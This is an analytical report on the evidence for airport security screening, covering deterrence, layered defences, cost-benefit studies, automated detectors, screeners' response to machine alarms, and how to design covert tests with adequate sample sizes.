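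Schneier supported his claims about reassurance with examples, not measurements. Researchers could test them by posting soldiers at a checkpoint on randomly chosen days and asking passengers how likely they thought an attack was and how well protected they felt. Both ratings might rise, since an armed soldier offers protection but also suggests there is something to fear. The researchers would then need to check whether the same passengers flew more or less often afterwards.

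## Can screening that misses most test items still prevent attacks?

Screening can stop an attack at the checkpoint, when an officer finds the weapon, or much earlier, if someone considering an attack decides that the risk of capture is too high. Covert tests measure only the first effect, because testers join the queue however likely they think they are to be caught. A miss rate of 95 percent therefore shows how little screening does against people who have already decided to try, but it doesn't measure how many people screening deters.

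### When does the risk of capture deter someone?

Economists who study crime treat the decision to attack as a bet. Suppose an attacker gains G from a successful attack and loses C if screening catches him. If the detection rate is d, the attack is worth (1 − d)G − dC to him on average. He stays away if this is negative, that is, when the detection rate times C exceeds the miss rate times G. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) state the same condition for hijackers in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*.

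| Detection rate | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 87% | More than 0.15G |
| 50% | More than G |
| 20% | More than 4G |
| 5% | More than 19G |

A checkpoint that finds 5 percent of weapons can therefore deter people, but only those who have far more to lose if caught than to gain if they succeed. Raising the rate from 5 to 20 percent lowers the loss needed for deterrence from 19 times the gain to 4 times, so modest improvements to a very bad checkpoint could matter a lot.

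Someone who hijacked a plane for money risked years in prison. A suicide attacker doesn't care about prison, but his organisation could still lose a recruit, a bomb and perhaps the rest of the cell if he is caught. However, Dugan and colleagues point out that terrorists may count an attempt as a success if it draws attention to their cause, even if they are caught or killed. If C is zero or less, no detection rate below 100 percent will deter them.

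The detection rate in this calculation is the attacker's estimate. If C is five times G, he stays away as long as he thinks the rate is above one in six. An attacker who thinks screeners find half of all bombs would give up even if they find only one in 20, but an accurate news report could change his mind.

This is a serious argument for keeping bad results secret. But secrecy hides weak screening from attackers only while it lasts, and bad results have been leaking for decades. Publishing good results would strengthen deterrence, so an agency whose checkpoints work has less to fear from openness.

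The 2015 leak does not seem to have prompted a wave of attacks. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, found no terrorist attempts on airliners in the United States between September 11 and the time they wrote. But attacks are so rare that three years is a short time to look for a change.

### The hijackings that stopped in 1973

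The best evidence that screening deters people comes from its first year. Rahmanan reports that hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, when universal screening began. Landes leaves out small private aircraft in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* and counts only one hijacking in 1973.

Landes used the pattern of earlier hijackings to estimate how many would have occurred if screening had not become compulsory and the chance of catching a hijacker had stayed at its 1972 level. He estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings by late 1976 in addition to the 11 that took place. In most of his estimates, screening before boarding accounted for a little over half of the reduction, and a higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun accounted for the rest.

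Several other things changed at about the same time. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, and the FAA required police officers at every checkpoint. Courts were also giving hijackers longer sentences, which averaged almost 30 years between 1972 and 1974. One type of hijacking had already stopped working. After a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in 1971, 17 others tried something similar, and none got away with it.

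Hijacking may also have been a fad that was ending anyway. It declined outside the United States too, from 174 cases in 1968–1972 to 56 in roughly the next four years, though the American decline was steeper, from 124 to 11. If a worldwide fad explained the whole decline, American arrests and sentences would have appeared to reduce foreign hijackings, but Landes found no significant effect. The comparison with other countries is imperfect because they were introducing metal detectors too.

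Dugan and colleagues analysed 826 hijackings worldwide up to 1985. They had to treat the metal detectors, the police officers and the Cuban agreement as a single change because all three came within about a month. Their estimates imply that the rate of new hijackings from US airports fell by about 80 percent after this change, with other factors held constant. A January 1972 order for tighter screening, which let airlines choose among several methods, had produced no such fall. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers were more likely to notice the metal detectors, which fits the idea that deterrence depends on what people believe.

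The effect on terrorists is less certain. The same estimates imply that non-terrorist hijackings fell by about 63 percent and terrorist ones by about 47 percent, but with only 123 terrorist cases, the second figure could be due to chance. Dugan and colleagues' conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorists is too strong, because the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance.

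Preventing one hijacking could prevent others. Dugan and colleagues cite a study by Holden, who estimated that each successful American hijacking for ransom led to two more attempts on average, while failed ones led to none. Dugan and colleagues also found more attempts after a run of successes in their own data.

But the results of 1973 are a poor guide to what a checkpoint with a 95 percent miss rate can do. Many hijackers then wanted to reach another country or collect a ransom, so they had reason to fear prison. Screeners were also much better at finding standard test objects, missing 13 percent in 1978. At that miss rate, the loss an attacker faces if caught has to be only 0.15 times the gain from succeeding to deter him, compared with 19 times at a miss rate of 95 percent. The hijacking record is good evidence that screening deters people who fear capture when it finds most guns, but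 we can infer little from it about suicide bombers facing screeners who miss most bombs.

### Did attackers choose other targets?

Some people whom metal detectors kept off aircraft may have attacked other targets instead. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased.

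One would expect this if attackers compare targets. Terrorists usually have options besides attacking a plane or doing nothing, which are the only two in the simple model. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) reviews studies that treat terrorists' choice of attack as a response to the government's defences. Suppose that C equals G and screening detects 20 percent of weapons. Attacking a plane is then worth 0.6G on average, so the attacker would still prefer it to doing nothing. But if he can get 0.7G from attacking a railway station, he will attack the station instead.

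A weak checkpoint could therefore protect aircraft while doing much less to protect people overall, depending on what attackers do instead. Replacing a bombing that would have killed 200 passengers with a kidnapping is still an improvement, but replacing it with a bombing in a crowded station may not be. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents, but the human toll was greater.

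The timing of the metal detectors is a problem for this study too, because kidnappings and assassinations may have increased for political reasons unrelated to airports. Public Safety Canada, a government department, summarised a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. According to the review, metal detectors reduce hijackings but only "may" shift attacks elsewhere. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website rates airport metal detectors and screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings.

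### Can other layers make up for a weak checkpoint?

The TSA describes aviation security as 21 layers, including intelligence, watchlists, checkpoints, air marshals and passengers. If attacks have to get past three layers that each miss half of all attacks, and the layers fail independently, only 12.5 percent get through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if all three layers miss the same attacks, half get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

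In practice, security layers are only partly independent. A shortage of officers could weaken the X-ray screening, the pat-downs and the supervision at the same time, and an airport employee could help an attacker bypass all three. A locked cockpit door is a more useful backup because it doesn't depend on how alert the officers were.

Stewart and Mueller's 2018 model is the most detailed attempt to combine the layers of security. It covers a terrorist organisation determined to bring down an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. They gave the checkpoint a 30 percent chance of stopping the attack, the FBI and police 25 percent, other passengers 25 percent, and many other layers 5 percent or less each. They also assumed 35 percent of bombs would be defective and an aircraft would survive half of all explosions. Multiplying the attacker's chances of getting past each obstacle gives a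 6.9 percent chance of success.

If the checkpoint stops nothing, an attack's chance of success rises from 6.9 to 9.9 percent. Stewart and Mueller express this as a small drop in risk reduction, from 93.1 to 90.1 percent. But it also makes successful attacks 43 percent more likely, which seems much less trivial.

Much of the protection in the model comes from bad bombs and sturdy aircraft. Without those two factors, the attacker would get past all the other layers about 21 percent of the time with the checkpoint and 30 percent without it. But even a checkpoint that misses most small test items may be partly responsible for the bad bombs. Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that it is hard to make a bomb small enough to get through screening but powerful enough to destroy a plane. With no checkpoint, attackers could use bigger and more reliable bombs, so their success rate would probably rise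 well above 9.9 percent.

Stewart and Mueller had little data, so their percentages are mostly judgements. They chose phrases such as "probably not" and converted them to numbers, in this case 25 percent. They defended the assumption that the layers are independent by showing that doubling or halving individual rates makes little difference, but this doesn't test whether the layers fail together. Their calculation for an attack with inside help is more informative because it has several airport layers fail at once, which raises the chance of success from about one in 15 to nearly one in nine.

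### Cockpit doors and passengers

The two changes that Schneier considers most important, strengthened cockpit doors and passengers who fight back, mainly protect against hijacking. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) estimated that existing measures would stop 93 percent of attempts to repeat September 11, even without air marshals or armed pilots. They assumed that a strengthened cockpit door stops 75 percent of the hijackers who reach it, and the estimate would fall to about 73 percent without it. Removing the checkpoint would barely change the estimate, but only because they deliberately gave it a low 10 percent chance of success.

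Stewart and Mueller gave passengers only a 5 percent chance of stopping a hijacking, although they thought the real figure could be far higher. Passengers fought back on the fourth plane on September 11, and passengers and crew subdued men who tried to set off bombs in 2001 and 2009. But a review by the aviation standards group RTCA, which Stewart and Mueller cite, concluded that passengers might not react in time to a sudden attack on the cockpit.

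### Is the checkpoint worth the money?

In their 2018 study, Stewart and Mueller also compared the cost of each layer with the losses it would prevent. They assumed a 15 percent chance each year that terrorists would attempt a bombing despite the deterrent effect of security, and that a successful attack would cost $25 billion. The table shows some of their results.

| Security measure | Benefit per dollar spent |
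|---|---|
| Resistance by passengers and crew | $140 |
| FBI and police | $0.69 |
| Dogs | $0.44 |
| Checkpoint, including document checks | $0.15 |
| Behaviour detection officers | $0.05 |
| Air marshals | $0.02 |

In their model, the checkpoint reduces the risk by 3.5 percentage points, so its expected benefit is 15 percent of 3.5 percent of $25 billion, or about $131 million a year. They compared this with $900 million, roughly the quarter of TSA checkpoint spending that remained after they assigned half to preventing hijackings and half of the remainder to deterrence.

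That last step leaves out deterrence, which may be screening's main benefit. An attack rate of 15 percent a year may be too high for a country where people with bombs expect a search, but nobody knows what the rate would be if the searches stopped. On Stewart and Mueller's other figures, the checkpoint would pay for itself if it faced about one determined bomber a year. They put the loss from an attack anywhere from $2.5 billion to $50 billion, and the top figure would double the benefit to about $0.29 per dollar. Including passengers' time in the costs would lower the benefit per dollar.

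Stewart and Mueller's conclusion about air marshals is harder to challenge. In their 2013 study, they calculated how many otherwise successful hijackings each measure would have to prevent to be justified, if each attack cost $50 billion. Air marshals would have to prevent more than two a year, and no plausible estimate of the threat is as high as two a year. Armed pilots would have to prevent one every 50 years, and a second barrier in front of the cockpit one every 200 years.

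Critics object that such a calculation treats terrorism like a natural hazard, although terrorists can study the defences and attack the weakest one. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists plan badly and choose targets almost at random. Even if most do, a calculation based on typical terrorists could underestimate the danger from a few competent ones.

### Extra deaths on the roads

Security can also cause deaths if it persuades people to drive instead of fly. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) estimates that screening all checked bags reduced passenger numbers by 6 percent and led to 129 extra road deaths in late 2002. The paper compares airports that had started this screening with airports that had not. At the airports with the new screening, passengers changing planes did not have to go through it, and their numbers did not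 fall, so an unrelated local problem is unlikely to explain the drop.

The number of deaths is much less certain. Blalock and colleagues estimated that people had skipped 3.2 million trips, averaging 2.7 flights each. They multiplied the lost passenger boardings by 15 road deaths per million, a ratio from their own study of driving after September 11. People may have driven differently in those months, when many were afraid to fly. The calculation also seems to apply the 6 percent fall to all of the quarter's passengers, although some airports did not start screening every bag until the end of December.

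Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes a claim by Mueller and Stewart that airport security causes 500 road deaths a year, about four times the estimate of 129. But Blalock and colleagues could not measure how long the effect lasted, and expected it to fade as airports made screening more convenient. Schneier also quotes a study that found 1,018 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, mostly on local roads. A simple switch from flying to driving can't explain most of those deaths, because it should have caused more deaths on highways than on local roads.

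The study's estimate is also for the screening of checked bags. Blalock and colleagues found that the TSA's takeover of passenger screening had little effect on how many people flew, so the estimate is not evidence that the checkpoint itself causes deaths. The estimate does show that a cost-benefit study should include what people do to avoid a security measure.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

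Police at Los Angeles airport had too few officers and dogs to cover every road and terminal, and attackers could learn a fixed patrol schedule by watching. Guards who try to vary their routine still tend to fall into patterns, according to ASIS International's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008).

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints, and three months later they used it to schedule dog patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the method, which models the problem as a Stackelberg game. The police first choose the probability of guarding each place, and an attacker who has observed those probabilities then picks a target. The program looks for the probabilities that give the police the best result against such an attacker.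 It also allows for different types of attacker and lets the police override the schedule.

Suppose one dog team has to cover two terminals. A successful attack is worth 2 to the attacker at the first terminal and 1 at the second, and he gets nothing if the team is there. If the team always guards the first terminal, he attacks the second and gains 1. If the team chooses a terminal each day by tossing a coin, he attacks the first and gains 1 on average. But if the team guards the first terminal on two days out of three, chosen at random, he gains only 0.67 on average whichever terminal he attacks.

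But random patrols can't make up for poor detection. If the dogs in this example miss half of all bombs, no schedule will reduce the attacker's expected gain below 1. The optimal schedule also depends on how well the police estimate what attackers want.

Pita and colleagues report that the police gave "extremely positive" feedback after a six-month trial, and the airport kept the program. This is good evidence that the program was practical, but not that it deterred anyone. In a better test, a red team would watch the patrols and predict where they would go next, under both the old schedule and the new one.

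### Why has there been no second September 11?

The TSA's defenders can point to 25 years without another attack on that scale. This rules out the most alarming interpretation of the test results. Suppose one bomber a year had reached a US checkpoint and screeners had missed 95 percent of the bombs. Suppose also that a fifth of the missed bombs had destroyed a plane, which is roughly the rate Stewart and Mueller's figures imply. The chance of 25 years without a successful attack would then be about one in 200. Capable bombers must therefore have reached checkpoints much less often than once a year, or screening must have been much better than the tests suggest.

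Several explanations fit the small number of attempted bombings in those years: screening may have deterred bombers, the police may have caught them earlier, or there may have been hardly any to begin with. Stewart and Mueller cite a count of 124 Islamist terrorism cases in the United States after September 11, none of which involved a plan to attack an airliner there. Fear of the checkpoint would explain that, as would a preference for easier targets. Terrorists did try to bomb US-bound flights from other countries, so they had not lost interest in aircraft altogether.

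The record of attacks would look much the same whether screening deterred half of them or none. Suppose that without screening there would be one attack every 20 years on average. The chance of 25 years without an attack would be 29 percent if screening deterred none and 54 percent if it deterred half. Such a period is therefore less than twice as likely if screening deters half of attacks, so it is only weak evidence that screening works that well.

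## Do automated detectors perform better than people?

In 2014, leaked findings by European Commission inspectors described X-ray staff at Frankfurt airport who did not know how to read the images. *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* (Bielby, 2026) reported that the airport's operator was introducing software that recognises prohibited items in carry-on bags and points them out to screeners.

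Software doesn't get bored, and a long run of harmless bags doesn't make it less likely to flag the next one. But like officers, it misses threats and raises false alarms, and a person usually has to deal with its alarms. A detector that beats officers when it works alone can therefore still do badly as part of a checkpoint.

### How the machines decide

All the main detectors turn a measurement into a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The threshold works like an officer's criterion, in that a more sensitive setting finds more threats but also flags more harmless things.

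A body scanner's software looks for places where the reflected waves differ from those a clothed body normally produces, and marks them on a generic outline of a body. These anomalies may not be weapons, so an officer has to find out what each one is.

A CT scanner takes X-rays of a bag from many angles and calculates how dense each part of it is. The software raises an alarm at anything with the density and shape of an explosive, according to the trade site Aviation Souk. Some harmless materials have similar densities, which is one source of false alarms.

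Software that detects prohibited items learns from X-ray images in which people have marked guns, knives and other objects, then outlines similar patterns in new images. This works best for objects that vary little in shape. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* explains that guns and knives suit this approach, while home-made bombs vary so much that they are far harder to recognise. Officers who train on a fixed library of projected images have the same limitation as the software, because the training images can't include an attacker's next device.

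Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) calls the face matching at the identity check "one-to-one" recognition because the system compares one face with one document instead of searching a database. It reports a mismatch if the two photographs are not similar enough.

### From the test set to the airport

European law sets minimum performance requirements for explosives detectors, according to *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*. The detectors commonly used for carry-on bags X-ray each bag from several angles. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that they detect 75 to 90 percent of explosives and flag 6 to 20 percent of harmless bags. CT scanners probably do better. In 2021, airports and manufacturers expected the scanners'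 false alarm rates to fall below 5 percent.

A machine that meets the standard in a laboratory may not meet it after years of use at an airport. Bumgardner told Congress that when the DHS Inspector General's office tested checked baggage screening in 2014, the TSA had no independent way to tell whether its installed explosives detectors still met the required standard. The TSA also had no process for finding out why equipment had failed a test. Five years later, some of the office's older open recommendations still concerned testing screening equipment.

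Laboratory tests of prohibited-item software differ from airport use first in the images. Researchers compare their programs on shared sets of X-ray images, which have become more realistic. *DERA* (2026) describes a move towards images with heavily overlapping objects and deliberately hidden items, and then towards high-quality images from airports. But *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), published in November, still lists severe clutter, overlapping objects and differences between scanners as unsolved problems.

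Two scanners can produce images that look alike to a person but differ in ways that affect detection software. *ALDI-ray* (2025) found that a program adapted to new scanners did better than one trained only on the original images. An airport that buys a program with excellent published results may therefore get worse results on its own scanners.

The usual score in this research, mean average precision, is also a poor guide to performance at a checkpoint. It combines results for many thresholds and kinds of object, whereas an airport has to choose one threshold and accept the resulting misses and false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, also depends on how common prohibited items are. Suppose a program detects 90 percent of prohibited items and flags 2 percent of harmless bags. About 98 percent of its alarms are right when half of the test images contain an item, but only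 about one in 23 is right when one real bag in 1,000 contains one.

Airports and regulators therefore need trials of the commercial products on realistic bags. Switzerland's civil aviation office has funded research on such products, according to CASRA (2023), a research centre in Zurich. Bielby (2026) reported in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that one product gained European certification in April 2026. Certification shows that the software met a standard in trials, but not how often it misses prohibited items at a busy airport.

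Body scanners use software called automatic target recognition. The best-known field test of this software is the Inspector General's 2015 audit, but no public result shows which misses were due to the software and which were due to the officers.

### Does face matching catch impostors?

The public results for face matching mostly concern honest people. When DHS tested the TSA's system on volunteers, it matched more than 99 percent of those who identified as white and 98 percent of those who identified as Black, according to MeriTalk. If those rates held at airports, the system would fail to match about 20,000 of every million Black passengers and fewer than 10,000 of every million white passengers.

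The system has to detect a face in front of the camera before it can compare it with another, and detection can fail too. In tests of a prototype for PreCheck passengers, the detection software succeeded 88 to 97 percent of the time, and less often for people with darker skin. DHS planned to let people take the photograph manually when the software failed.

When the system rejects honest passengers, an officer can check their documents, and the main result is a delay. Accepting someone with another person's passport is more dangerous. A high match rate for honest volunteers doesn't measure how often that happens, since a system that accepted everybody would match 100 percent of them.

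Officers checking faces by eye make mistakes too, so an imperfect face-matching system could still be an improvement. David Pekoske, then head of the TSA, said face matching had done better than visual checks in the agency's own operational evaluation, according to Defense Daily's *Biometrics Demonstrating Advantage in Operational Evaluation, Pekoske Says*. This is plausible, but he gave no figures in the published remarks, and the TSA has overestimated how well its checkpoints work before.

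The Inspector General has since run covert tests of the system. *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), a critical Bureaucracy Times blog post about the audit summary published on 15 September 2026, reports that auditors tested whether the system catches fraudulent IDs and persons of interest. The tests led to three findings and six recommendations. The TSA accepted five recommendations and rejected one, and two were still unresolved. The summary omits the number of tests, the miss rate and the content of the findings because they are classified or otherwise withheld.

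Much more is public about privacy. The company that supplies the identity-check machines could extract images of passengers' passports and driving licences without the TSA's knowledge, as *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) also reported. According to Bureaucracy Times, the company did this during troubleshooting and software work. The TSA had no policy on it, kept no log and could not confirm that the company had deleted the images. Routine deletion of passengers' data worked properly. The TSA accepted all three recommendations about the supplier, but one was still unresolved.

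So the public knows how often the system recognised honest volunteers in a laboratory, but not how often it stopped testers with fake documents at an airport. Bureaucracy Times also cites a 2024 GAO report, which found that face recognition in general has become more accurate in laboratories, but that hardly anyone has rigorously studied its accuracy in the field.

### The New York subway trial

A trial outside airports shows how false alarms can far outnumber real finds when threats are rare. In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested scanners made by the company Evolv at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News.

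Twelve of the 130 alarms, or about one in eleven, were correct. The true share may be lower, because the police declined to say whether the knives were illegal weapons or permitted tools, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* pointed out that the police statement also left out the number of officers, the length of each screening and how many riders refused.

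The trial could not measure misses, because it did not establish what the riders who set off no alarm were carrying. The scanners found no guns in 2,749 scans, but the published counts could have been the same if they had missed every gun. Even if they missed none, that result would be consistent with up to about one rider in 900 carrying a gun.

Mayor Eric Adams had predicted that every turnstile would eventually detect guns. Suppose one rider in 10,000 carries a gun and the scanners detect 90 percent of guns. Among a million riders, the scanners would find 90 guns. They would also stop about 43,000 people without guns, at the trial's false alarm rate of 4.3 percent, so about one alarm in 480 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one rider in 11,000.

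The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Evolv in 2024, alleging that the company had made false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv had insisted that its product was not a metal detector, but in the complaint, which EFF quotes, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal. The scanners had also missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a school stabbing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

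Evolv settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* asked a federal court to enter an agreed order that banned unsupported claims about the scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts.

### What officers do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, an officer might see something suspicious but let the bag through because the software marked nothing. The opposite mistake is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms start to ignore correct ones.

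CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes an experiment in which professional screeners searched X-ray images with help from one of three simulated explosives detectors:

| Simulated detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
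| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were right. They did better than chance at telling which alarms were right, dismissing a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones. But with the sensitive detector, they also dismissed about half of the correct alarms for the hardest targets, so the detector alone would have found more of those targets.

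The effect could be worse at an airport, where simulated explosives from tests and projected images appear in only 1 to 2 percent of the images screeners see. At that rate, between one in 24 and one in 12 of the sensitive detector's alarms would be correct, compared with almost one in three in the experiment.

In their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues analysed results from 98 screeners. The simulated detector flagged 75 percent of the bombs and 9 percent of the other images. On easier images, screeners dismissed 42 percent of the correct alarms and missed 60 percent of the bombs that the detector had not flagged. On harder images, they dismissed 54 percent of the correct alarms and missed 82 percent of the unflagged bombs.

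These rates make it possible to estimate what would happen if every alarm led to a search, with screeners still checking the remaining images:

| Arrangement | Bombs flagged, easier / harder images | Harmless bags flagged, easier / harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 75% / 75% | 9% / 9% |
| Screener judges each alarm | 54% / 39% | 9% / 3% |
| Every alarm leads to a search, screener checks the rest | 85% / 80% | 17% / 12% |

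On the easier images, screeners found more bombs with the detector than without it. They would have found even more if they had accepted all of its alarms. Huegli and colleagues recommend a further search of every bag that triggers an alarm.

Their conclusion that screeners relied too heavily on the detector when it raised no alarm is less well supported. Screeners without a detector also missed many of the bombs in the easier images, and no group searched the harder images without one. Some screeners may have missed the unflagged bombs because they could not see them, which would be a failure of sensitivity rather than automation bias.

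A later experiment supports this interpretation. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave 99 screeners a detector that again flagged 75 percent of bombs, but these bombs were easier to recognise. Screeners found 90 to 93 percent of them, so they must have found at least 60 percent of those the detector missed. People who can recognise a threat evidently don't always stop looking because the detector raises no alarm.

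In the same experiment, the detector sometimes marked a harmless spot in an image that contained a knife elsewhere. Screeners whose detector made this error found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than screeners whose detector gave false alarms only on harmless bags. The false alarm may have drawn their attention away from the knife, or they may have stopped searching once they had dismissed it.

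Advice also helps some people more than others. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, found that an automated aid improved the performance of students but not of certified screeners. The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did, but not necessarily because they deferred to it. The aid was usually right, so people who were good at finding weapons would often have agreed with it even if they had ignored it.

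### Is this like deferring to a person in authority?

Hofling's nurses followed a doctor's order even though the drug's label contradicted it. Screeners in these experiments, by contrast, rejected half or more of the alarms. If anything, they gave correct alarms too little weight.

When a detector marks nothing, an officer has a reason to stop looking. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an object is a bomb, and a detector like the one in the 2022 experiment doesn't mark it. If the detector's errors are independent of the officer's, the officer's estimate should fall to about 22 percent, which is still far too high to let the bag through. An officer who treats the missing mark as proof that the bag is safe shows automation bias.

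The social pressure is also different. A machine can't be offended or argue back, so an officer can overrule it without the confrontation that Milgram's volunteers faced. But managers choose the machine and write the rules for using it, and an officer who overrules it may have to explain a delay or a miss to them. Officers who seem to defer to the machine may therefore sometimes be deferring to their managers.

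Trust in the detector doesn't seem to explain much of why screeners follow it. In the 2022 experiment, their trust ratings did not reliably predict how often they followed it, although with 59 people a weak link could have gone unnoticed. In the 2025 experiment, the average trust rating was only about 3 out of 7.

### Where the errors go

Automation helps most when a machine detects things people struggle to see, raises few false alarms, and officers have a clear rule for responding to its alarms. Explosives detectors can meet these conditions. According to CASRA, airports in most countries already send every bag that triggers an explosives alarm to a second officer for a search.

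That rule prevents the X-ray operator from dismissing a correct alarm, but the second officer can still fail to find the bomb. If nearly every search turns up nothing, the cry-wolf effect may shift from the operator to the officer doing the searches. The experiments did not include the search, so they did not measure this.

Another way to save labour is to show officers only the images that trigger an alarm. The software certified in April 2026 is approved for this "alarm-only" screening, Bielby reported. How much this lowers the detection rate depends on how good officers are at finding what the software misses. In the 2022 experiment, their checks of unflagged images added about 10 percentage points to the detection rate on easier images and 5 on harder ones. In the 2025 experiment, they added at least 15. Officers who see only flagged images may also lose practice at searching ordinary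 bags.

Software can also make different checkpoints miss the same things. Two officers may overlook different items, but copies of the same program have the same weaknesses when they run on the same kind of scanner with the same settings. An update can correct a weakness at every airport at once, but until then an attacker who gets past one checkpoint has a better chance at the others.

In the 2022 and 2025 experiments, X-ray experts placed the simulated detectors' alarms by hand, and the screeners knew the error rates and practised with feedback. The results are therefore good evidence about how people respond to advice, but not about how well any commercial product works. Measuring that would take covert tests that record separately whether the machine raised an alarm, whether the operator accepted it and whether the search found the item.

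## How should an automated screening system be tested?

Testers can check screening software much as they check officers, by sending test items through it among the real bags and passengers. Most of the rules for fair testing come from airports, where officials often learned them after running unfair tests. The best public model is the TSA's Inspection office, whose methods GAO largely approved in 2019. With some changes, the same rules suit AI systems that screen text, images or requests for misuse.

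### A protocol for a checkpoint

The testers should not work for the operator or the supplier, because TSA staff who tested their own airports got flattering results. Inspection's testers are independent of the airports they visit but report to TSA management. A regulator or an inspector general would have less to lose from a bad result.

Nobody at the checkpoint should know a test is coming, since officers have recognised testers and even a test bag. Inspection also discards a result if the officer has faced the same item in an earlier test. Software is unlikely to recognise a tester, but its supplier could adjust it before an announced trial. The testers should therefore check that the software version and alarm threshold match those the airport uses every day.

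Test scenarios should reflect the most likely and most deadly threats, not just staff judgement. Reliance on staff judgement had led Security Operations to neglect PreCheck lanes. According to GAO, the TSA changed its local programme in April 2019 so that likelier attacks would make up more of the test scenarios. Inspection generally skipped weaknesses it already understood. That would be a mistake with software, because an update can bring back a weakness that an earlier one removed, so testers should repeat old scenarios after each update.

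Every test of a scenario should use the same item, hidden in the same way. Otherwise, two airports' results could differ simply because one had easier items, which was a risk when airport teams built their own. Inspection leaves building the items to headquarters specialists in explosives, physical security and intelligence.

The testers should also decide in advance which results they will exclude. If a scanner breaks down and lets the item through, that should count as a miss, although TSA testers once declared such tests invalid.

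Inspection designs a form for each scenario to record details such as when the tester arrived, whether the officer stopped the X-ray belt and which brand of machine was used. These forms can reveal that most misses happen on one brand, if testers fill them in for detections too. In 2008 GAO found that the TSA's national testers had not systematically recorded what led to higher pass rates.

A trial has to include the officers who respond to the machine, because screeners in one experiment dismissed about half of a detector's correct alarms on difficult images. It must also measure both misses and false alarms. Airport tests have usually counted only misses, while the New York subway trial counted only false alarms. Testers can get both figures by also counting the alarms on ordinary passengers in the same lanes during the same hours.

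Finally, each finding needs an owner and a deadline, because the TSA sometimes took up to seven months to choose an office to fix a weakness. Since June 2019 its rules have allowed 60 days to name an owner and draw up a plan. The TSA also reviews every case quarterly and refers missed milestones to a group that includes the head of the agency. GAO closed its recommendations after seeing the new rules, but these don't prove that repairs became faster. A retest would be better evidence. Inspection sometimes retests a weakness after the TSA has closed the case, but it would make more sense to retest before closing it.

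The TSA has since applied several of these practices more widely. It had concluded that neither its airport teams nor its headquarters teams produced test results reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it introduced Index Testing, in which specially trained teams take standard items to a sample of airports chosen to represent the country. The programme tracks detection rates for certain items over time, which the older tests could not do reliably.

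### How many tests does a comparison take?

An airport choosing between two scanners needs enough tests to tell them apart. If p₁ and p₂ are the true miss rates and p̄ is their average, the number of tests for each scanner is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of finding a difference between two equally good scanners (the significance level). The 0.842 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that exists (the power). For miss rates of 5 and 10 percent, the top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, so each scanner needs about 435 tests.

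| True miss rates | Tests of each scanner |
|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | About 75 |
| 5% and 10% | About 435 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |

If the airport tested each scanner 280 times, as many tests as Inspection ran for one scenario in fiscal year 2016, it would have a 61 percent chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 5 and 10 percent. With 70 tests of each, the number in the Inspector General's 2015 audit, the chance would be about 20 percent.

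The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If testers run ten tests at each airport and results from the same airport are slightly correlated (0.05), they need 45 percent more tests, or about 630 for each scanner.

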